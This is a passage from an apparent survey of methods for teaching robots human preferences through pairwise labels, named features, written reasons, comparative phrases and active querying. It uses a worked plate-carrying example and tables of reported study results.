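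Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs. Errors in the labels made the policies worse, often without lowering accuracy on new pairs. But all the labels in the main experiments came from trajectories recorded beforehand. Tien and colleagues suggest that asking about the robot's new behaviour as it learns could correct some of these mistakes. They also suggest using people's knowledge of which features matter.

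### Asking which feature mattered

The method in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* adds one question to each comparison: which feature is most responsible for your preference? The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. In the form that the researchers used to fit β to people's answers, the probability of naming feature f is

P(f | θ) ∝ exp(β|θ_f × ΔΦ_f|)

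where ΔΦ_f is the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. The researchers estimated β at 3.8 in a pilot study. With that value, the first person in the plate example would name speed near the glass with a probability of 68%, and the second with a probability of 20%. If the program considered both equally likely beforehand, the answer "speed" raises the probability of the first person's weights to 78%. A thousand labels on A and B would have left it at 50%.

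Ten people answered 20 questions of each kind in a driving simulator. They then compared the resulting driving styles in new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. In the pilot study, people unexpectedly chose between trajectories more reliably when they also had to name a feature, with a β of 5.65 instead of 1.6 for the choice itself. For a reward difference of 0.3, that would raise the share of correct choices from 62% to 84%. The extra question may have made people think harder, but the program had also selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

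Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from what people leave out. If someone describes which features mattered, the program treats the others as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new labelled pairs by swapping the irrelevant values between the two options. Suppose the first person says "B, because it's slower near the glass". Swapping promptness gives A′ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) and B′ = (0.3, 0.2, 0.8), and the program records that B′ is better than A′. The original label and the new one together imply

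θ₁ ≤ −0.4 × |θ₃|

This rules out the second person's weights, because θ₁ would have to be −0.6 or lower when θ₃ is −1.5.

The inference can also create false labels. When the first person compares B with C, B wins partly because it is slower near the glass and partly because it arrives sooner. If they mention only the speed near the glass, the program infers that B would still win if the two swapped promptness values. But C would then win, 0.25 to 0.1.

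Peng and colleagues' method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from plain labels required, especially when only a few features mattered. They tested it on choices between mushrooms and between flights, not on robots. In their study of 36 people, those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who had to compare every feature took longer and found the task harder.

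A reason can also help identify which part of a trajectory mattered. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people explain their choice in a text box. GPT-4 converts the explanation into features, each with a sentiment (positive or negative) and a magnitude (high or low). For "moved at a slower pace", it might return speed, positive, low. The program then finds the part of the preferred trajectory where the speed was lowest and trains the reward network to score that part higher. With the preference label alone, the network would have to infer which moments made the trajectory better.

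In a study with 40 people, a simulated robot learned to reach a goal while moving among pedestrians. With 400 comparisons each, the version with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, and the version without them reached about 0.6. Participants who had a preference explained it 61% of the time. GPT-4 identified the features correctly in 86% of cases and the sentiment in 77%, but the person hadn't mentioned 11.5% of the features it returned. It misread speed most often. Holk and colleagues suspect this was because the robot was supposed to reach its goal quickly but also keep people comfortable, so "fast" could be praise or criticism.

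### Using a reason as a direction

All three methods need a list of features that a program can measure. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* presents ReCouPLe, which needs no such list. Like the method of Yang and colleagues, it represents trajectories and sentences as embeddings of the same length, but the person gives a label with a reason instead of asking for a change. In the paper's example, every training pair contains a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the trajectory that picks up the red one. The label alone doesn't distinguish a preference for large boxes from a preference for red ones, but adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" does.

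Let φ be the embedding of a trajectory, g the embedding of the task description, and ψ the embedding of the reason. The reward is r = φ·g. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = [(φ·ψ) / ‖ψ‖²] × ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward then splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·g and r⊥ = φ⊥·g. T5 computes g and ψ and stays fixed, so training changes only the trajectory encoder.

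Take the plate embeddings from the section on comparative phrases, φA = (0.5, 0.1) and φB = (−0.2, 0.5). Suppose the reason "because it's slower near the glass" has the embedding (−0.8, 0.6) and the task has the embedding (0, 1).

| Trajectory | r∥ (along the reason) | r⊥ (remainder) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| B minus A | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

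For the label "B is better", training minimizes a reason loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss applied only to the part of the reward that the reason explains:

L_reason = −log σ(r∥(B) − r∥(A))

This alone wouldn't stop the network from also using colour, or any other coincidence, in the remainder. A second loss limits the remainder, and it comes in two versions. The equality version penalizes any difference:

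L_eq = (r⊥(B) − r⊥(A))²

The inequality version only asks the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does, and adds the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward:

L_ineq = −log σ([r∥(B) − r∥(A)] − [r⊥(B) − r⊥(A)]) + L_BT

A third loss applies when r∥ exceeds a set share of the reward, to stop training from moving the whole reward into the reason's direction.

In the plate example, the remainder favours A by 0.08. If that difference comes from A's earlier arrival, the equality version trains the robot to ignore a delay that the person cares about. The inequality version allows the delay to count against B, as long as the lower speed counts for more.

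### Tests with swapped colours

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks in which an arm had to pick, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward still ranked the better trajectory higher. The table shows averages over the tasks. "Object data" means the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers.

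| Method | Object data, 2 tasks | Object data, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Labels and a separate reason score | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

The two-task reward trained on camera images and labels alone was wrong more often than right, because it had learned to rely on colour. Reasons made the largest difference in this setting. They added almost nothing with object data and four tasks. Those comparisons included large red cubes in two tasks and large blue cubes in the other two, and this variety had already removed much of the ambiguity.

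The method with a separate reason score trains the network to recognize which trajectory fits the reason better, but it doesn't restrict what the reward can depend on. Its weaker results suggest that a network can learn the reason and still base the reward on colour. An ablation supports this, since removing the loss on the remainder lowered ReCouPLe's average accuracy in the two-task test from 87.2% to 72.6%.

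In the picking task, adding reasons helped more than collecting more labels. After the colour swap, the equality version was right 73% of the time with 200 comparisons per task, while the labels-only method was right 69% of the time with 2,000. People also wouldn't have to explain every choice. Accuracy on picking was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and 82% when all of them did.

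The equality version did best with the cubes, where only size mattered. The inequality version did better in a test with varied reasons, in which the background colour coincided with the better trajectory. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the inequality version was right 79% of the time on pushing a puck and 90% on pushing it past a wall, compared with 37% and 23% for the labels-only method. The varied reasons also helped a little with an unfamiliar task, moving a puck without a wall in the way. After training on three related tasks, the equality version scored 66%, compared with 55% for labels alone and 50% for guessing.

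A program wrote all the reasons in these tests, and in the cube tasks the reason was always true and complete. Varying the wording, even with negations such as "smaller cube is not picked", slightly improved accuracy on picking, but all the variants expressed the same preference. The tests didn't include two people with opposite reasons, such as "because it's slower" and "because it's faster". T5 may give these similar embeddings, and unlike Yang and colleagues, the researchers don't train it to separate them.

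In the most recent work in this line, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare trajectories of a simulated off-road vehicle and tick ready-made reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their network learns from 350 comparisons to predict both the choice and the reasons. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised success from 67.5% to 77.5%. The policy without the learned reward used no human feedback, so this gain doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. The design resembles the separate reason score in the cube tests, because one part of the network predicts the reasons and another predicts the reward.

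### Comparing on named criteria

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents FPL, a method that shows a person two complete trajectories and asks which is better on each of several named criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The person can add criteria in their own words. These separate choices replace the one overall choice that a reason explains.

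Naming a criterion helps most when each trajectory is better in a different way. In one task, the robot had to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. It might pick up the toast with its gripper in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and different annotators may disagree, but they can easily say which was more hygienic.

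FPL uses a single reward model for all criteria. The model is a vision-language network that receives the camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" It gives a score at each step, based on the images so far, and the sum is the trajectory's reward r(τ | l) for criterion l. If a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ on the criteria l₁ to l_K, the loss for that pair is

L = −Σₖ log σ(r(τ₁ | lₖ) − r(τ₂ | lₖ))

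with the sign reversed for any criterion on which they prefer τ₂. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, added up over the criteria. Because the criterion is part of the question, the model can treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as related without anyone merging them into one category.

Torne and colleagues then train the policy on the scores without combining them into one reward. They fine-tune π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to reproduce recorded attempts, including bad ones. Each attempt's instruction includes its scores, as in "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, smooth: -0.8". A score of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so a user can later ask for high scores. The researchers can also collect new attempts, have people compare them, and train again.

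They tested FPL with a real arm on four tasks, with 20 attempts per method. The table compares FPL with a policy that copies demonstrations and successful attempts, and with two versions of FPL that learned from overall preferences. One used as many pairs as FPL, and the other used about as many separate judgments.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
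|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, equal pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, equal judgments | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, copying successes. The bowl task widens this gap. It favours FPL because each bowl was one of the criteria, and the other policies had no comparable way to be told which bowl to use. Without that task, FPL averages 73% and copying successes 40%, a gap of 33 points. For the shorts, the researchers lacked the resources to match the number of judgments exactly, but they spent more time collecting labels for the overall-preference method than for FPL.

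The simulated results are mixed. In a task where an arm had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 79% for the same number of overall preference judgments. The standard errors are 9 and 6 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

In the other simulated task, the arm placed a nut on one of two pegs. Some demonstrations for the left peg were fast and others slow, but all those for the right peg were slow. When asked for the right peg and high speed, FPL combined the two and worked faster than any demonstration for that peg. Its throughput, which counts both success and speed, was 1.19, compared with 0.73 for overall preferences with the same number of judgments. The standard errors were 0.01 and 0.05, so the difference is clear. But the simulated version had a separate output for each criterion and didn't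 process any language, so the result supports judging speed and position separately but provides no evidence about naming them in words.

### What the annotators did

For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of trajectories and made 1,477 judgments, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Hygiene, speed and the quality of the plating came up most often. In the other three real tasks, the researchers had fixed the criteria in advance, so the toast task is the main evidence that people can supply useful criteria themselves.

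The useful criteria also changed as the robot improved. While it was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged mainly whether it had made each fold, and later paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. A fixed question about overall quality can't show which of these criteria an annotator used.

People made each judgment 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched the two videos once and then answered several questions. With five judgments per pair, a person would still spend about 2.7 times as long on each pair as on a single overall choice. Asking the five questions together saves time if the robot can use all the answers, but if the person cares about only one criterion, the other four questions mostly waste the person's time.

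### The trade-off between criteria

Comparing A and B on each criterion separately distinguishes the two people in the plate example. The first person prefers B's speed near the glass but A's arrival time. The second has no preference about the speed and prefers B's arrival time.

Like comparative phrases, however, these answers don't show how much delay the first person would accept. Someone with the weights (−0.1, 0.5, 1) would give the same two answers but prefer A, which scores 0.82 for them against 0.67 for B, so an overall label would distinguish these two people.

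FPL leaves the decision to whoever sets the target scores. For the plate, they might ask for a high score on speed near the glass and an average one on arrival time. Torne and colleagues list how to choose these scores as an open problem. Choosing them is difficult because the best combination, like some of the imagined trajectories of Yang and colleagues, may be impossible to achieve. Averaging the criteria into one reward would avoid the choice, but a version that did this succeeded in only 18% of attempts at the simulated container task. That version also trained the policy differently, so averaging may not fully explain the low success rate.

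A robot could instead ask for the overall choice as well as the criteria. If the first person answers "B" overall, "B" for speed near the glass and "A" for arrival time, the weights must satisfy

θ₁ ≤ −0.4 × θ₃, with θ₃ > 0

The overall answer rules out someone who prefers A, and the answer about arrival time rules out someone who wants the plate late. Feature questions already combine an overall choice with one named feature, but the feature must come from a fixed list. FPL accepts criteria in people's own words but doesn't collect the overall choice.

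## How much feedback sentences and pairwise labels need

Few people will answer hundreds of questions to teach a robot how they like a plate carried, so it matters how much the robot learns from each answer. Information theory measures this in bits. An answer that rules out half of n equally likely possibilities carries 1 bit, and an answer that identifies one of them carries log₂ n bits.

A pairwise label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. Yang and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to use language instead. In their Robosuite task, a phrase asks for more or less of one of five features. That makes ten possible requests, so a phrase carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Their kitchen arm task has three features, which lowers the limit to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A sentence such as "half as fast within ten centimetres of the glass" can provide more information, but only if the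 program can use the numbers.

### Why the robot learns less than the limit

People make mistakes when they compare trajectories, which reduces the information in each label. Suppose the robot thinks the person's reward for trajectory A is equally likely to be 0.3 higher or 0.3 lower than for B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the label then provides 0.72 bits at β = 10, but only 0.016 bits at β = 1, where mistakes are more common.

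A program also loses information when it misinterprets a phrase. If it always identifies the right feature but reverses the direction 15% of the time, about the error rate of Yang and colleagues' encoders, it loses 0.6 of the 3.3 bits. Predictable phrases carry less information. If nine out of ten people would respond to A with "slower near the glass", and the rest would split evenly among the other nine requests, the average response carries 0.79 bits, less than a good pairwise label.

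Feedback may also give the robot information that doesn't help it choose a trajectory. Suppose the robot knows the weights on clearance and promptness, and considers every weight on speed between −1 and 1 equally likely. B is the right choice if the speed weight is below −0.4, which has a probability of 30%. The person says "slower near the glass", and the robot concludes only that the speed weight is negative. It has gained 1 bit, but it is less sure which trajectory to choose, because it was 70% sure that B was wrong and is now only 60% sure that B is right.

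A reliable label on A and B would have settled the choice, although it carries only 0.88 bits on average. Repeating "slower" doesn't help if the robot learns each time only that the weight is below zero, because the sign gives the direction of the preference but not how much delay the person would accept.

### Simulated users

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in their Robosuite and Meta-World simulations. For each query, the program either showed a random trajectory and received a phrase, or showed a random pair and received a label. The simulated user chose labels by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the worse trajectory.

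The researchers used the same two measures as in their tests of the explicit and implicit losses. One was cross-entropy, which is low when the learned reward r predicts the same choice probabilities as the true reward R:

CE = −[P_R log P_r + (1 − P_R) log(1 − P_r)]

P_R and P_r are the probabilities of preferring the first trajectory in a pair under each reward. The other measure was the true reward of the top-ranked trajectory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

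Cross-entropy fell faster with phrases in both environments. The chosen trajectory also reached a true reward of 1 after fewer queries, especially in Meta-World. Hirota and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more simulated users in Robosuite and again found that phrases worked better. The results are learning curves, and neither paper gives the number of queries saved.

In the later experiments, as pairwise labels accumulated, cross-entropy kept improving but the chosen trajectory got worse. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the reward learned to fit the average pair at the expense of the best trajectory. The plate example shows how the two measures can diverge. The person's true order is B, A, D, C. A reward that swaps C and D and one that swaps A and B both get five of the six pairs right. The first still ranks B highest, but the second ranks A highest, so the robot rushes the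 plate past the glass.

The simulated speaker had an advantage over real people because it compared every trajectory with the best one available. In the earlier example, A is the best trajectory for someone with a weight of only −0.2 on speed near the glass, so a simulated user with that person's weights would mention speed after A no more often than any other feature. A real person might well say "slower" without realizing how much later the plate would arrive.

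A simulated user's request for less speed therefore indicates that slowing down is worth the delay, whereas a real user may simply want the robot to go slower. The simulated user who gave labels didn't need to know whether slowing down was worthwhile, because it only had to compare two trajectories. For this reason, the simulations probably overstate the advantage of phrases over labels.

### Ten people and a kitchen arm

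Yang and colleagues then had ten people teach the kitchen arm. Each person gave 20 phrases about random trajectories and 20 labels on random pairs. Half started with phrases and half with labels. After every five queries, they watched the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest and rated it from 1 to 5.

The ratings were significantly higher with phrases (p < 0.05), as measured by the area under the rating curve, which counts early improvements as well as the final result. Participants also answered survey questions about how fast the robot adapted, whether they noticed it learning, and how this affected their experience and trust. Phrases scored 23.9% higher on average and did better on every question.

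Participants took 11.3% less time to answer a query with a phrase than with a pairwise label, even though they had to type the phrase. They watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to deliberate over pairs that were nearly equal. At that rate, 20 phrases take as long as about 18 labels, so most of the advantage came from learning more per query rather than from answering faster. The time per phrase also varied more, partly because some people wrote long sentences. Speaking would probably be quicker than typing.

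Participants could say that they were satisfied with one method, both or neither:

| Satisfied with | Phrases | Pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

More people found labels convenient, presumably because choosing between two options takes less thought than deciding what to say.

With phrases, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth query. The researchers suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, since there were only ten participants and their ratings varied widely. They also suggest that people may have been more lenient early on, when they had watched only five trajectories, whereas five labels require watching ten. It is also possible that the reward really did get worse for a while, for example because the program misread some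 phrases. The study's results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

The study favoured phrases in some ways. The same ten people had already used phrases to search for better trajectories with this arm, so they had more practice with phrases. The instructions suggested wordings such as "move faster" and "avoid the pan better", which matched the features in the training sentences. Participants also had an average age of 24 and rated their machine learning experience at 4.1 out of 5.

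The task left little to learn about trade-offs. Participants were all instructed to have the robot pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, and only the speed was left to personal taste. A harder test would use people who disagree about how much delay a wider detour is worth.

### Choosing which trajectory to show

In these comparisons, the program chose trajectories at random, which wastes queries on questions whose answers it could predict. Active querying instead selects each question to learn as much as possible from the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, developed the version that Hirota and colleagues later adapted to language.

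An obvious approach is to ask whatever the robot finds hardest to predict. But the answer may be unpredictable because the person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They also prove that volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions at the time, gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. Their alternative maximizes information gain:

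gain = H(answer | question) − average over θ of H(answer | question, θ)

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights θ, which is high when the person finds the choice difficult. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

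As in the earlier case, suppose the weight on speed is equally likely to be 0 or −1, but the person now sometimes makes mistakes (β = 10).

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or an identical copy of A? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B or C? | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| A or B? | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A and B are still the best pair to ask about first, and they yield more than twice as much information as a pair picked at random from the four candidates. A random pair would yield only 0.25 bits on average, since two of the six pairs give no information about the weight on speed.

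Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program gives each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.4 bits per question, the plate robot asks about A and B once. After the answer "B", it assigns 89% probability to a weight of −1. The best remaining question would gain only 0.28 bits, so the robot stops. In the researchers' simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, and users of a real robot found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

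### Active querying with phrases

With comparative phrases, a query is a single trajectory, and the possible answers are phrases. To compute the information gain, the program needs to know how likely each phrase is. Hirota and colleagues assume that a person whose favourite trajectory has the embedding φ* responds to a trajectory φ with the phrase ψ with probability

P(ψ | φ, φ*) = ψ·(φ* − φ) / Σ ψ′·(φ* − φ)

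The sum runs over all phrases ψ′. As written, the formula gives negative values to phrases that point away from the favourite, so it makes sense only if the program leaves those phrases out. It also becomes zero divided by zero when the person is watching their favourite, so the model cannot represent satisfaction.

The program isn't given φ*, but it has a distribution over plausible reward weights. The researchers assume that the reward is linear and that the weights and embeddings all have a length of about 1. The highest-scoring embedding then equals the weights, so each plausible set of weights also represents a plausible favourite. The program samples weights from the distribution, samples phrases that people with those weights might use, and shows the trajectory with the highest information gain. After each phrase the user gives, it updates the distribution and repeats the process.

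For example, suppose the robot has narrowed the person's favourite down to B or D, the plate embeddings are the ones used earlier, and "arrive later" has the opposite embedding to "arrive sooner".

| Shown | If the favourite is B | If the favourite is D | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "slower" 89%, "later" 11% | "slower" 57%, "later" 43% | 0.10 bits |
| C | "slower" 88%, "sooner" 12% | "slower" 77%, "later" 23% | 0.18 bits |

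C is the better trajectory to show because it arrives between B and D, so a person who wants B may ask for an earlier arrival and one who wants D may ask for a later one. A arrives before both, so the requests after it are more alike. C still yields only 0.18 bits, far below the 2-bit limit for four possible phrases, because "slower" is the most likely response whether the person wants B or D.

Hirota and colleagues compared this method with three other active methods in simulation. One chose trajectories in the same way but used the average of the sampled linear weights as the final reward, without training a neural network on the feedback. The other two trained several reward networks at once. One of these used the networks to calculate information gain, and the other showed the trajectory on which the networks disagreed most.

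All four methods performed similarly, but the researchers' method had the best cross-entropy in both environments. It reached a high true reward slightly sooner in Meta-World and did about as well as the others in Robosuite. The researchers suspect that their networks were too similar to give usefully different predictions. All the simulated users had linear rewards, which also suits a method that assumes a linear reward. Active querying with phrases beat random querying with phrases in both simulations.

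The benefit of active querying was less clear with people. Another ten people taught the kitchen arm with 20 phrases about random trajectories and 20 about actively chosen ones. Active querying scored 8.31% higher on the survey questions on average. Its trajectory ratings were also higher, but not significantly (p < 0.33 over the whole session).

The small number of trajectories probably explains much of this. The program had only 32 to choose from, so 20 different random queries would cover more than 60% of them. In simulation, it chose 50 queries from hundreds of trajectories. A home robot that can plan many different motions would be closer to the simulation in this respect.

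### Language and actively chosen pairs

Hirota and colleagues compared active phrases with random phrases and with random pairs, but not with active pairs. Their active method differs from the pairwise baseline in both the type of feedback and how queries are selected, so its advantage over that baseline doesn't show how much language contributes. Random pairs are also a weak baseline, as the plate example suggests.

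The closest test comes from Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*. Their method combines the two kinds of feedback. A user first describes their preferences, and a language model proposes several sets of weights for named concepts such as safety or scenery. Pairwise labels then refine these weights:

P(θ | labels, language) ∝ P(labels | θ) × P(θ | language)

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry model, and the second gives more probability to weights close to the language model's proposals. The user can also add explanations during the process.

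The researchers tested MAPLE with simulated users on two problems, planning car routes on real maps and doing chores in a grid-shaped house. They compared it with B-REX, which learns from labels alone. When each method had five random pairs, MAPLE predicted 85% to 88% of route preferences correctly, depending on the language model, while B-REX predicted 79%. In the house, MAPLE scored 83% to 92% and B-REX 82%.

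Language did not always help. In the house, the weights from GPT-4o-mini produced behaviour that fell short of the best possible by 3.90 on average, compared with 1.40 for B-REX, because the weights were far off for some instructions. In the route problem, B-REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's as labels accumulated, so the initial description helped mainly when there were few labels.

The researchers also measured the angle between the learned and the true weights, which depends on the ratios between weights and therefore on the trade-offs. With MAPLE, this angle hardly changed as labels came in, so most of what it learned about the trade-offs came from language. Unlike "slower near the glass", the descriptions in this test contained much more than a direction. One asked for "a moderate focus on speed and low importance on time". People can express trade-offs in words if they state how much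 each thing matters to them.

In a second experiment, the program chose the pairs actively instead of at random. MAPLE again did better than B-REX with active pairs, so language adds something even then. But MAPLE received both labels and language, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 phrases teach a robot more than 20 well-chosen pairs.

The active baseline was also weaker than it could have been. The paper's formula gives a pair a higher score when a person would be less sure of the answer, averaged over the plausible weights. In the plate example, the two identical trajectories score 0.50, B and C score 0.19, and A and B score 0.08, the reverse of their order by information gain. Accordingly, the simulated users could answer about 64% of all route questions but only 43% of those the program selected. The share rose to 58% when a language model filtered out questions that seemed too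 difficult. Pairs chosen by information gain would have been a stronger test, but that comparison is still missing.

### Data collected before the user says anything

Twenty phrases were enough for the kitchen arm only because the researchers had already collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences to train and test its encoders.

The comparison with labels can still be fair. In the researchers' formulas, the learned rewards take trajectory embeddings as input whichever kind of feedback the person gives, so the labels appear to have benefited from the same encoder training. But a robot that learns only from labels could use hand-made features directly and wouldn't need a sentence encoder. For someone deciding which robot to build, encoder training therefore counts as a requirement of the method that uses phrases.

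Whether the 321 recordings are worth making depends on how many people use the robot. If phrases save each user ten answers, and recording a trajectory takes as long as giving one answer, the recordings save time overall starting with the 33rd user. If the robot needs new recordings for every kitchen, they may never save time overall. The figure of ten is only an illustration, because the studies don't report how many answers phrases save.

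Methods that use a general language model avoid most of this data collection. QuickLAP needs no recorded pairs to interpret "stay far from the cones", and MAPLE uses language models without further training. These methods still depend on engineers having already supplied measurable features or concepts, and on the enormous amount of text used to train the language model, but nobody has to repeat that work for each new user.

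### Cheaper pairwise labels

Large pretrained models can also reduce the human effort that pairwise supervision takes. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score robot videos, using more than one million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns partly from pairs of videos that people didn't have to compare. A program pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video of the requested task with one of a different task. It can also play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and label the original as better.

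Training on these pairs made the scores much better at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, a model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding pairs raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. In one test on a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards helped raise the success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and people did nothing except reset the scene between attempts.

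So a robot can learn whether it has done a task without any labels from its user, but not how the user wants the task done. Trajectories A, B and D all deliver the plate, and Robometer has no information about who is nervous about the glass. Speed is especially hard to judge because the program reduces every video to eight frames. The researchers do this to stop the model from treating a video's length as a sign of quality, but the length also reveals a slow delivery.

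*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method in which a small model labels most pairs of clips and a more reliable oracle, either a person or a large vision-language model, labels the rest. The small model compares each image in a clip with a description of the task, such as "open the door", and prefers the clip whose images match the description better overall.

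These labels contain many errors, so the program checks each one against the reward it has learned so far. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label. If the learned reward gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, the program reverses it. The oracle labels as many of the uncertain cases in between as the budget allows. The program also uses the oracle's answers to improve the small model.

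In tests on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched a method that relied entirely on the oracle while using 50% fewer oracle labels on most tasks and up to 80% fewer on the harder ones. When the small model had already learned a related task, ROVED used 75% to 90% fewer labels. In the best case, it performed as well with 2,500 labels as the other method did with 25,000.

That is still far more than the 20 answers per person in the kitchen study, but ROVED's labels teach a robot a task from scratch, whereas the participants' answers selected among trajectories the researchers had already recorded. At five seconds per label, 2,500 labels would take a person about three and a half hours. A manufacturer might accept that once for each task, but hardly any user would spend that long on each preference.

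Machine labels also depend on the task description, so everyone who wants the door open gets the same labels. A user could describe the task as "carry the plate slowly past the glass", but the small model scores each image separately, and a single image doesn't show speed. *VOTP*, the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to what a user would need. It extends a handful of labels to unlabelled videos by measuring how similar the videos are. If the original labels came from one user, the extended labels could reflect that user's taste. The extended labels would also repeat any ambiguity in the original ones.

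### Feedback and results by method

The table first lists methods for learning a user's preferences, then methods for learning a task. Their outcomes differ too much to rank the methods by the number of answers alone.

| Method | Data or models needed beforehand | Feedback | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative phrases, Yang and colleagues | 321 trajectories, 496 sentences | 20 phrases per user | Higher trajectory ratings than with 20 labels on random pairs |
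| Active phrases, Hirota and colleagues | The same | 20 phrases per user | Survey scores 8.31% higher than with random queries; no significant gain in trajectory ratings |
| MAPLE, Mahmud and colleagues | General language model, measurable concepts | A description and 5 labels per simulated user | 85–88% of route preferences correct, against 79% with labels alone |
| Feature questions, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* | Hand-made features | 20 labels per user, each with a named feature | People chose the resulting driving style over one learned from labels alone 74% of the time |
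| QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues | General language model, hand-made features | Steering corrections with spoken comments | Lower error in the weights than with steering alone |
| FPL, Torne and colleagues | Pretrained robot policy, recorded attempts | 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs for one task | 70% success at plating toast, against 10% with a similar number of overall judgments |
| ROVED, Ghosh and colleagues | Pretrained vision-language model | As few as 2,500 oracle labels for one task | Matched a method that used 25,000 |
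| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | Over one million trajectories | No labels from the user | Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% |
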